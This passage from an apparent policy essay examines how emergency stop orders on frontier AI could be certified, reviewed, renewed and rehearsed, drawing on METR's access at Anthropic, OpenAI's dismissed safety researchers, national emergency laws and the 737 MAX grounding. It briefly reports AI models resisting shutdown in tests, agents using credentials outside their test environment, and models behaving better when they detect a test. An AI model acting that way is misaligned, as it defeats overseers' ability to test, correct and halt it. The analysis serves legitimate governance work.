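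The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report, which included examples left out of the public version. Some of these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a view nobody could have reached from the published report alone. But the reviewers had only the internal report to rely on, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions in response to the company's comments.

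The terms had already improved by the time that review came out. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to remove sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

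Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact METR's November assessment of AI research at the company. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate concern. METR was free to disclose the gaps and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust even though they could not check the conclusion.

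It can be difficult to certify that a trigger has been met. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". If the holder of an emergency power had asked whether the trigger was met, it could not have acted on this answer unless the rules specified what to do when a crossing was plausible. The rules should allow a short hold when the certifier cannot rule out a crossing, which is the standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, but require a more definite finding for a long halt.

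Referees have changed what developers do and know. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found inadequate support for a conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to publish a corrected version. In August, while collecting transcripts of its models' tests to give to METR, Anthropic found some that its own search for break-ins had missed. These contained a fourth incident, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, up from roughly 141,000 the first time, and found nothing else as serious.

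### Government testers

AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's CAISI, test models under voluntary agreements, often before release. This can work well. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

But neither institute has a legal right to enter a laboratory or see a model, so a developer that expects a bad result can refuse access. The EU's AI Office can demand access, though possibly not to unreleased models.

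CAISI is also part of the department that issued the June order, and the public learned of CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from that opinion. A government tester needs the right to publish its findings even when they embarrass the holder of the emergency power, and a director whom the holder cannot dismiss for publishing them.

### What independence requires

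The developer should not choose the referee. The holder could keep a list of qualified teams and assign one by lot, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or a legislature could license them, as the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would do with private verification organisations. A lottery needs several teams, and for frontier models there may be only a handful in the world. Until there are more, the holder could at least rotate them and have a second team back-check the first by repeating a random tenth of its tests, which doesn't require a large pool.

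The money for external referees should come from a levy on all frontier developers, paid into a common fund that none of them controls. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators already exclude anyone who holds equity in the company. They should also bar evaluators from free use of its models beyond what the evaluation needs, because that use is worth money.

A referee needs access before an emergency begins and must keep it during any dispute with the developer. The access should cover unreleased models, internal deployments, logs, and private conversations with staff, and a contract or law should stop the developer from withdrawing it while an inquiry is open. Such deep access also creates a new target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May, once through an endpoint that METR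 had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. For the most sensitive material, evaluators should work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic now does.

The referee should be free to publish its conclusion, how confident it is, and that something is missing. A developer may have good reasons to hide a training method or instructions for an attack, but it should not have the final say on what stays hidden. Someone both sides accept, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, could settle disputes over redactions within two or three days.

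Current practice falls furthest short on speed. METR reported on the Hugging Face break-in about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, which is fast for an investigation but much longer than a seven-day hold. Its November review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. A referee working to the holder's timetable would have to give a provisional answer first and its full reasons later. Staff who already work inside the company could do this more easily than a team that still has to request access.

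### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a referee with good terms needs employees who are willing to talk to it. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) says the three replied a week later in an open letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies.

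*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an investigation found the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not give details. A laboratory has secrets worth protecting, and an employee who decides alone what to send outside can do real damage, even with good motives.

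The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job and OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the case would discourage former colleagues from disagreeing openly.

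Outsiders cannot tell who is right because neither the messages nor the investigation is public. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that management had not enforced before. METR did publish a detailed report on the break-in in August, so it had received a good deal of information. The dispute is more likely to harm the next inquiry. An OpenAI engineer deciding whether to mention an odd log entry to an evaluator now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over outside communication, and that staying silent avoids that risk.

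California's frontier AI law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible colleague, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients. A designer can fill this gap with a written protocol that lists what staff may share with the referee and authorises truthful answers to its questions. The company could still discipline someone who leaks a trade secret to a competitor. But before dismissing an employee over contact with the referee, it should have to show its evidence to someone outside management, such as the chair of its safety committee.

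### The Oversight Board and Donald Trump's accounts

The most useful example for review after an emergency stop is the Oversight Board, which Facebook, now Meta, set up to review its decisions on posts and accounts. The company chose the first co-chairs, who helped pick the other members, and put $130 million into a trust to pay for the Board. The company must follow the Board's rulings on particular cases but not its policy recommendations.

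President Trump praised his supporters in two posts as they attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook removed the posts and blocked him for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely, and two weeks later it asked the Board to review the decision.

On 5 May the Board upheld the suspension, because the posts had praised people engaged in violence while there was a serious risk of more violence. But it rejected the indefinite term, since Facebook's rules contained no such penalty and the company had not said what would end it. The Board also refused to decide whether Trump should return. It accused Facebook of seeking "to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case to the Board, and gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty.

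Facebook responded a month later, on 4 June. It set Trump's suspension at two years from the original date, published a scale of penalties for public figures during civil unrest, and promised that before letting him back it would ask experts whether the danger had receded. It restored his accounts in February 2023 with harsher penalties for any new offence, then dropped those penalties in July 2024. In January 2025, after Trump had returned to the White House, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

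The review helped the company's power survive. The Board judged the decision to act separately from the length of the penalty, so it could correct Facebook without condemning it for acting in an emergency. A reviewer that can only uphold or strike down an order must either excuse the holder's mistakes or humiliate the holder. But the settlement suggests that a favourable ruling offers little protection once the target of an order gains power over the holder.

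The case also shows the limits of a reviewer that depends on the company for its facts. Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions and only partly answered two more. Some of these were about whether the platform's design had made Trump's posts more visible. The ruling came 118 days after the indefinite suspension began. A customer who had lost access to an AI model would have found another long before then.

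### Capture, standing and evasion

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

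METR's reviews count against the harshest version of this charge. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate five days after moving into Anthropic's offices, which an evaluator that wanted to keep Anthropic happy would not have done. But published criticism cannot reveal what a friendly reviewer never thought to look for, and METR has not yet had to say anything that would make Anthropic give up a flagship model. Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can revoke access. A developer could fix this immediately by signing a contract that guarantees access, and its willingness to sign would be a fair test of its intentions.

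An honest and expert referee may still lack *democratic standing*, the right to decide for everyone else. When Twitter permanently banned Trump in January 2021, a spokesman for the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, objected that legislators should set the limits of free expression, not the managers of a company. People would object in the same way if six nonprofit researchers issued a certificate that took a model away from hundreds of millions of people. The objection has little force against fact-finding, since nobody needs a mandate to read a log, but it has more force against a certifier whose finding automatically triggers a halt. For a public stop power, a legislature should create the certifier's role, and whoever holds the power should be able to overrule the certifier by a recorded vote with published reasons.

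A holder may also use a referee to avoid deciding, as the Oversight Board thought Facebook had done. AI makes this easier because the evidence will nearly always be open to dispute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A holder who asks a referee whether a model is safe can expect a long, qualified answer, and may then ask for more work instead of deciding. The holder should instead ask the referee narrow questions about events, such as whether agents used credentials from outside their test environment, and keep the decision about what to do.

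Each request should set a deadline for both the referee and the holder. If the referee's answer is late because the developer withheld something, the delay should count as an alarm, as an overdue test would. If the referee is simply slow, the holder should have to decide using the evidence it has and take responsibility for the decision.

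## Setting expiry, review and restart conditions

A referee can report that a danger has passed, but somebody still has to end the order. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may run again.

A stop order can end through expiry, review or a restart condition. An expiry date makes the order lapse unless someone renews it. This guards against inertia, because officials are blamed if something goes wrong after they lift a restriction but seldom have to explain leaving one in place. Review by a court or legislature guards against orders issued without authority. A restart condition sets out what a developer must prove before it resumes work. It protects the public from a restart before the fault is fixed, and the developer from officials who keep adding demands.

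An expiry date on its own gives the developer a reason to wait instead of fixing the problem. Suppose a suspension costs a developer 1 unit of money a day, and a repair would take 12 days and cost 10 units. If the order ends after 30 days regardless, the developer loses 30 units by doing nothing and 40 by making the repair. If proof of repair ends the order at once, repairing costs only 22. But with a restart condition and no expiry date, a holder of the power who is never satisfied can keep the order going forever.

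### Canada's nine-day emergency

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 relies heavily on expiry and review. In the Department of Justice Canada's published text, a declaration of a public order emergency takes effect at once and lapses after 30 days. The government must put its reasons and a motion of confirmation before both houses of Parliament within seven sitting days, and either house can end the emergency by voting the motion down. Twenty members of the House of Commons or ten senators can also force a debate on revocation, which must begin within three sitting days and last no more than ten hours. To renew the declaration, the government must have reasonable grounds to believe that the emergency will continue, and it must re-examine every order it has made. After the emergency ends, an inquiry must begin within 60 days and report to Parliament within 360.

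The government first used the Act on 14 February 2022, against protesters who had blockaded central Ottawa and several border crossings over Covid-19 restrictions. The measures let police declare no-go zones, made towing an essential service that operators could be compelled to provide, and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved (National Observer, 2022). The House of Commons confirmed the declaration a week later by 185 votes to 151 (The Conversation, *Emergencies Act revoked after 10 days of police clampdowns helped end blockades*, 2022). The government revoked the declaration on 23 February, before it reached its 30-day limit and while the Senate was still debating it, so only the House voted.

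The later reviews reached opposite conclusions. The compulsory inquiry, the Public Order Emergency Commission (2023), found that the government had met the Act's "very high threshold". According to CPAC's *The Commission's Report*, the commission's head, the judge Paul Rouleau, added that he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and that reasonable people could disagree. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's authority. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (January 2026) upheld that ruling and agreed that the measures had infringed freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches.

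The appeal judges treated the Act's requirements as tests the government had to meet. They held that "serious violence" against property meant physical damage, so blocking trade was not enough. Canada's security service had advised that the Ottawa blockade did not threaten national security. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) stresses that the Cabinet could have sought a second assessment but acted before anyone had written one. The blog's author, the legal scholar Paul Daly, helped the lawyers for one of the challengers. Jain (2026), in *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers*, adds that people whose accounts the banks froze by mistake had no procedure for getting them unfrozen.

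The power has survived, though in a narrower form. The Act is still law, and Justin Trudeau, the prime minister who invoked it, stayed in office for three more years and left for largely unrelated reasons. A future government could probably expect people to obey a second declaration, but it would need better evidence of violence and a better explanation of why ordinary law was not enough. This could change, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October to hear the government's appeal, with written arguments due as late as May 2027 (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* docket, 2026).

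By then, more than five years will have passed since a nine-day emergency. Review that slow can settle the limits of a power for the next holder, but it comes too late to help the people the first order hurt. The inquiry was much faster. Its conclusion favoured the government, but it still helped the courts, because the judges accepted evidence that had first come out at its hearings. A designer of a stop power could easily copy this by requiring a published inquiry after every serious order, including those nobody challenges.

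### South Korea's six hours of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024, the first declaration in 45 years. The constitution lets a president do this alone but requires him to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it. Soldiers and police blocked the Assembly building, and some lawmakers climbed its walls to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law, with none against. The Cabinet lifted it about six hours after it began.

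The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him the following April. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. The appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). Kim's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that Yoon is also serving a final seven-year sentence for offences including denying Cabinet members their right to deliberate and falsifying the official proclamation.

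The president lost office and parliament's check on martial law survived, which was the right result. The presidency kept its power to declare martial law. Parliament strengthened the check in July 2025 by barring soldiers and police from the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025).

It was a close call, however, because martial law would have continued if the troops had kept enough lawmakers out. A proposed constitutional amendment would have reversed that default by making martial law void unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours, according to *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* (Kim and Shim, 2026). The amendment failed in May 2026 when the main opposition party stayed away. Only 178 members attended, and at least 191 were needed, according to *Constitutional amendment on martial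 law powers fails in South Korea* (Son, 2026).

The boycott also exposes a weakness in the proposed default. If a stop order lapses whenever the reviewing body fails to approve it, a developer can defeat the order by persuading a few members not to attend. Designers can reduce this risk by appointing alternates in advance and letting a majority of those present decide.

On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years for approving drone flights into North Korea. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the court found he meant to provoke the North and so create the conditions for martial law. Someone who holds emergency powers may deliberately create the trigger for using them, as well as misread one, which is another reason to have someone else certify that the trigger has been met.

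Canadian judges found that ministers had misjudged the evidence and declared their order unlawful, but did not punish them. South Korean judges punished a president who had sent troops to stop the legislature from reviewing his order. The earlier decision rule implies that an official who holds a stop power will act too late if they fear losing office over an honest mistake. The rules for that power should therefore protect an official who gave honest reasons that a reviewer later rejected, and remove one who fabricated evidence or obstructed the review.

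### Emergencies that outlived their reasons

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 had a legislative check much like South Korea's. Article 48 let the president take any measures needed to restore public security, including suspending seven basic rights. He had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, at once and revoke the measures if it asked. But Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag.

In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the government's budget, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by emergency decree. When the Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and soon issued a revised version of the decree. In the September election, the Nazi party went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, who had proposed the revocation, then tolerated the government's decrees because they feared another election. In 1932 the president issued roughly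 sixty emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, a decree under Article 48 suspended civil liberties "until further notice", and it stayed in force until 1945.

Article 48 did not cause all this alone, since the Depression and the lack of a parliamentary majority made ordinary government very hard. But the revocation clause failed because members who used it could lose their seats at a time chosen by the person they were checking. A stop power has the same defect if its holder can dismiss, replace or stop funding the people who review its use.

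The American case is less dramatic and in some ways closer to what might happen with AI. In 1973, a Senate committee found that the country had been under a declared emergency since 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which each emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. The two houses of Congress could also end an emergency at any time by a resolution that the president could not veto.

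In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot exercise legislative power without presenting its decision to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the emergencies law in 1985 to comply. Ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so 34 senators can block it. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

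Expiry clauses remained valid after *Chadha*, but they do little by themselves because a president can renew an emergency by issuing a brief notice. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency that Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Presidents also used annual emergency renewals to keep in force the export rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. The parent statute of those rules lapsed in 2001, and Congress didn't pass a permanent law until 2018. Hardly anyone objected during those 17 years, since the temporary measure worked and the country needed export controls.

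A simple calculation separates the length of an order's term from the quality of its renewal. If an order comes up for renewal every T days, and whoever decides ends a mistaken order with probability d each time, a false stop lasts on average

T / d days

With 30-day terms, a false stop lasts about 33 days on average if renewals are careful (d = 0.9) and 600 days if they are routine (d = 0.05). Cutting the term to seven days would still leave a routinely renewed false stop in place for 140 days on average. Very short terms also make it more likely that a justified stop will end too early. Suppose a danger lasts 90 days and each vote has a 97 per cent chance of correctly extending the order. With 30-day terms, the order needs two renewals and has a 94 per cent chance of lasting long enough. With seven-day terms, it needs 12 renewals and the chance falls to 69 per cent. Designers should therefore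 worry more about who renews an order, and on what evidence, than about making its term as short as possible.

### Emergency powers compared across countries

In *State of Emergency*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that about nine in ten constitutions worldwide contain emergency provisions, and that half of the governments with such provisions used them during the pandemic. Abuse is fairly common. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* classes as unlawful 115 of the 853 declarations it covers, or about 13 per cent.

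In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency advantages, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

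That last finding counts against the earlier advice to let three of seven members impose a first hold. The finding is only a correlation, and countries where leaders can easily declare emergencies may protect rights badly for other reasons. A constitutional emergency also gives a government many powers at once, whereas a hold on one model's release is a single power that lasts a week. The low threshold is defensible only while the power stays that limited. If the same three members could also suspend a public model or renew the hold, they would have the kind of easy, broad power that the study associates with harm.

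### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Some orders should last until the developer proves that it has repaired the fault. The best-documented model is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered on 13 March 2019 after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

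The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date. Boeing predicted several dates for the aircraft's return to service, and in December 2019 the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, objected that its schedule was unrealistic. While the aircraft was grounded, FAA pilots found a separate fault in the flight-control computer during testing, and engineers found wiring that might short-circuit. An order that expired after six months could have let the aircraft return to service with both problems unresolved.

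In August 2020 the FAA published its proposed conditions and invited comments from the public. It lifted the grounding on 18 November, after 20 months. Before an airline could carry passengers on a grounded aircraft, it had to do four main things:

1. install new software, in which MCAS compared two sensors and could not keep activating;
2. separate the wiring that might short-circuit;
3. test the sensors and make a flight without passengers;
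4. give its pilots new training, including time in a simulator.

The FAA's own inspectors would also check each newly built aircraft, a job the agency had largely left to Boeing's staff. Regulators in Europe and China did their own reviews and let the aircraft return to service after the FAA did.

The grounding power survived its hardest test in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and the airlines obeyed. Each aircraft returned to service after passing a specified inspection, in most cases within weeks. The cause was missing bolts, a manufacturing fault unrelated to the software that Boeing had repaired in 2020. Proving that a known fault has been repaired does not rule out others, so the FAA sensibly refused to let Boeing increase production until it was satisfied with the company's quality control.

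AI models are harder to clear than aircraft. Aircraft of one type are nearly identical, and engineers can reproduce a sensor fault repeatedly in a simulator, but a model may respond differently to a slightly reworded request or behave better because it detects a test. Airlines could also fly other aircraft during the MAX's long grounding and expect it to remain useful afterwards, but most frontier models would be obsolete after 20 months. A developer facing a halt that long might retire the model instead of repairing it, and carry the fault into the next one. The restart condition should therefore also apply to successors built from the same model or with the same faulty safeguard.

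### Accuracy against proof

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the related problem of when countries that have agreed to cap AI training should relax the cap. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke looked at specifies the conditions for ending it entirely. A good condition for relaxing a cap should be accurate, meaning it is met only when the danger has fallen, and verifiable, meaning everyone can tell whether it is met. These two requirements usually conflict. A fixed date is perfectly verifiable, but developers can spend the waiting time preparing to race ahead, and everyone with an interest knows when to lobby. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not accept its judgement.

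Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, and ranks accuracy above verifiability. This suits a treaty lasting years. An emergency order should weight accuracy and verifiability more equally, because the developer and the holder of the emergency power will be arguing within days over whether the developer has done enough. A demand to "show that the model is safe" would cause disputes because it is vague, and a developer could game a required test score, as it could any published rule.

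A better condition would require the developer to reproduce the failure that caused the order, explain it, and show that the repair also stops close variants that independent testers have kept secret. Fable 5 returned after Anthropic trained a filter against one bypass, but the government had not said publicly beforehand what would be enough. If nobody yet understands the failure, Finke's arrangement is useful on a smaller scale. The order can run for a fixed term while the referee investigates, and the holder of the power must set the full conditions before renewing it.

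Deadlines should bind the holder as well. Once the developer submits its evidence, the holder should have a few days to accept it or list specific faults. After that, the holder should raise a new objection only if new facts support it. If the holder does not reply, the case should go to the reviewer. Ending the order automatically would be simpler, but it could put a dangerous model back online simply because the holder was short of staff.

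Access can return gradually, starting with a small group of users and more monitoring. The developer should perform any duty that matters to safety before full access returns, because it has little to gain by doing so afterwards, as Italy's dispute with OpenAI suggests.

### How far constitutional evidence applies

Unlike a government, a company's board or trust can't enforce an emergency order with police and courts, and voters can't remove its members. Its order depends on the cooperation of staff and suppliers, so it is much more likely to collapse within days than to last for decades. OpenAI's directors lost that cooperation before an expiry date could have mattered. For a board or trust, an end date may be useful mainly because it reduces resistance. Staff who know that a halt ends in 30 days unless outsiders agree to extend it have less reason to resign in the first week.

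When Canada's House of Commons confirmed the emergency, elected members also took responsibility for it. A board that renews its own order provides no comparable accountability. A company's holder of emergency powers therefore needs someone outside the company to approve a long extension, such as an arbitration panel named in the charter. The charter must also bind the company to the panel's ruling, because the panel has no police to enforce it.

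The evidence fits regulators better, especially the American record of renewals, since a government agency can also come to like a temporary power. But Bjørnskov and Voigt measured deaths and damage to basic rights, while a stop order mainly harms a wealthy company and its customers. The company can afford excellent lawyers, so it should be able to obtain review more easily than Canadian protesters could. It may still prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June, and then no court rules. This is the best reason to make review automatic instead of waiting for somebody to sue.

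The lessons about incentives carry over best because they don't depend on armies or elections. Reviewers will avoid confronting the holder of emergency powers if the holder can punish them, and a renewal that needs only one signature will become routine in a company as easily as in the White House.

### Model terms

The terms below are suggestions for the four most restrictive uses of a stop power. The initial durations match those in the ladder of measures, and renewal would also need the rising number of votes proposed earlier.

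| Measure | First duration | Renewal test | Review deadline | Restart evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on a release | 7 days | A second independent alarm, or a safety test that the developer still has not completed | Referee's provisional findings by day 3; full review by day 30 if the hold continues | A completed test, or an explanation of the alarm that the referee accepts |
| Suspension of one model | 30 days | Evidence from the past 14 days that the fault remains and that limits on use would not contain it | Interim ruling on the holder's authority by day 7, full ruling by day 30 | A repair that stops the original failure and secret variants of it, then a staged return |
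| Halt to training | 30 days | The same, plus a reason why the developer cannot safely continue part of the work | As for a suspension | A known cause, secured systems, and monitoring that catches a deliberate repeat of the failure |
| Full shutdown | 3 days | A new finding that the danger still extends across models or that the developer lacks control | Hearing before the first renewal, full ruling by day 30 | Proof that the developer has regained control, then one model at a time |

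A restart condition should end the order as soon as the developer meets it, even if that happens on the second day. The expiry date limits how long the order can last if whoever holds the power stops collecting evidence. A developer's refusal to provide evidence should count in favour of renewal, because otherwise the developer's easiest option would be to wait for the order to expire.

No holder acting alone should extend any of these orders beyond 90 days. A public holder should need the approval of a court or a vote in the legislature, and a company's holder should need the approval of the outside panel. If the reviewer cannot meet in time, a single judge or alternate should be able to extend the order once, for seven days, after which it should lapse.

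The holder also should not be able to let an order expire and issue the same one the next morning, as Hindenburg in effect did with his budget decree. A new order on the same facts should count as a renewal and need the same evidence as any other renewal. This rule could cause harm if the old facts turn out to matter more than anyone realised, so a referee's new analysis of old logs should count as new evidence.

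A published inquiry should follow every suspension, training halt or full shutdown, starting within 30 days of the order's end and reporting within six months. Canada allows almost a year, but a frontier developer may release several new models in that time. The inquiry should examine the restart as well as the stop, including whether the repair still works on later models.

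## Rehearsing the stop and issuing the first order

An order with the right votes, good evidence and a clear end date can still fail because nobody is able to carry it out. Anthropic had this problem in June 2026, when it could not sort its users by nationality. A holder can find such gaps beforehand by testing the controls and practising the decision.

### What has stopped harmful AI systems

The broadest evidence is Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the other 1,213, Perez recorded what had stopped the system or, if nothing had, whether anything could have. Perez settled most disagreements between the models using rules fixed in advance and counted the remaining doubtful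 cases against the paper's argument.

In 972 incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, officials ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. Built-in cut-offs worked in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 failures, somebody could have used an available stop and didn't. Rehearsal would probably help most in these cases. In the other 632, either legal authority or technical capacity was missing.

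| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technical capacity missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

For agents, capacity was missing in 30 cases and authority in only 5. Of those 30 cases, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the finding is less directly relevant to frontier developers than it sounds. Many of the physical harms came from chatbots, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice, and a better off switch might not have prevented those.

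The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable than the division of cases into missing authority and missing capacity. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed 5. In 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority, both models cited the rule that classes deepfakes and similar content as a legal failure.

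The law gives developers little reason to prepare. Of the forty instruments Perez surveyed, seven have binding stop requirements: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only three of these deal with halting a running system. No instrument in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that an AI agent runs on. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't provide for halting a running model.

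### What must be ready

An agent could be halted in at least six places. Perez lists the model, the connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the electricity. Different companies often control these, and halting one may not stop work at another. For example, if the developer cuts off the model, a payment the agent has already ordered may still go through.

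The developer needs separate controls for each model, group of users and region. These controls also need to cover customers who use the model through a cloud company. The developer can test them on dummy accounts by switching off one model in one region and checking that everything else still works. Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so the controls should run on systems that the models cannot access.

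It also needs a list of customers whom a sudden stop could endanger, such as hospitals, water companies and security teams that use the model to find flaws before attackers do. Sales records show who pays for the model but not always what they use it for. For each customer on the list, the developer should record a contact who answers at night, the task at risk and a fallback, which can often be an older model unless it has the same fault. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients or authorise payments.

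Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators need, and a developer in a hurry may delete a dangerous model. Before a shutdown, staff should copy the logs, settings and model weights to a store that neither the model nor the developer's managers can alter. Deleting the model would not settle the danger because, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a developer may be unable to prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy.

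Finally, somebody has to define a *safe state*, because the AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in one but doesn't explain what it is. A chatbot can stop mid-sentence without harming anyone, whereas an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them unusable. Developers can learn which stops are safe by halting agents partway through realistic tasks and inspecting the results. Perez also suggests a delay before some actions become irreversible, so that a person has time to cancel a bank transfer, for instance.

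CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that a compulsory off switch is itself a weakness. An attacker who captured an AI developer's shutdown controls could disrupt banks and power grids that depend on the developer's models. The article compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later.

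The danger is real, but the comparison is weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can already switch it off. Most of the extra risk would come from letting outsiders operate the switch, so the holder should instead send its order to named people at the developer. They should confirm the order through a second channel, and carrying it out should require two members of staff.

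There is a case for doing this work soon. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while only a few can run it. Halting use is therefore much harder than halting training once copies have spread, and the controls described here stop working if the weights leave the developer. Barnett also lists society's growing dependence on AI as a change that would be hard to reverse.

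### What drills can and cannot prove

Suppose an order depends on eight separate steps, from reaching the members to switching off the last region. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, all eight work only 66 per cent of the time. If practice raises each step to 99 per cent, the whole order works 92 per cent of the time.

An unreliable order also makes the holder slower to act. Let x be the chance that the order works. The earlier decision rule becomes

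p × x × B > C + (1 − s)V

With the earlier values for a sturdy power (B = 100, C = 5, V = 40, s = 0.9), a perfectly reliable order is worth giving once p, the chance of a real emergency, is above 9 per cent. At 66 per cent reliability the threshold is about 14 per cent, and at 92 per cent it is about 10 per cent. Unreliability probably raises the threshold more than these figures show, since a failed order would damage the power more than a successful one.

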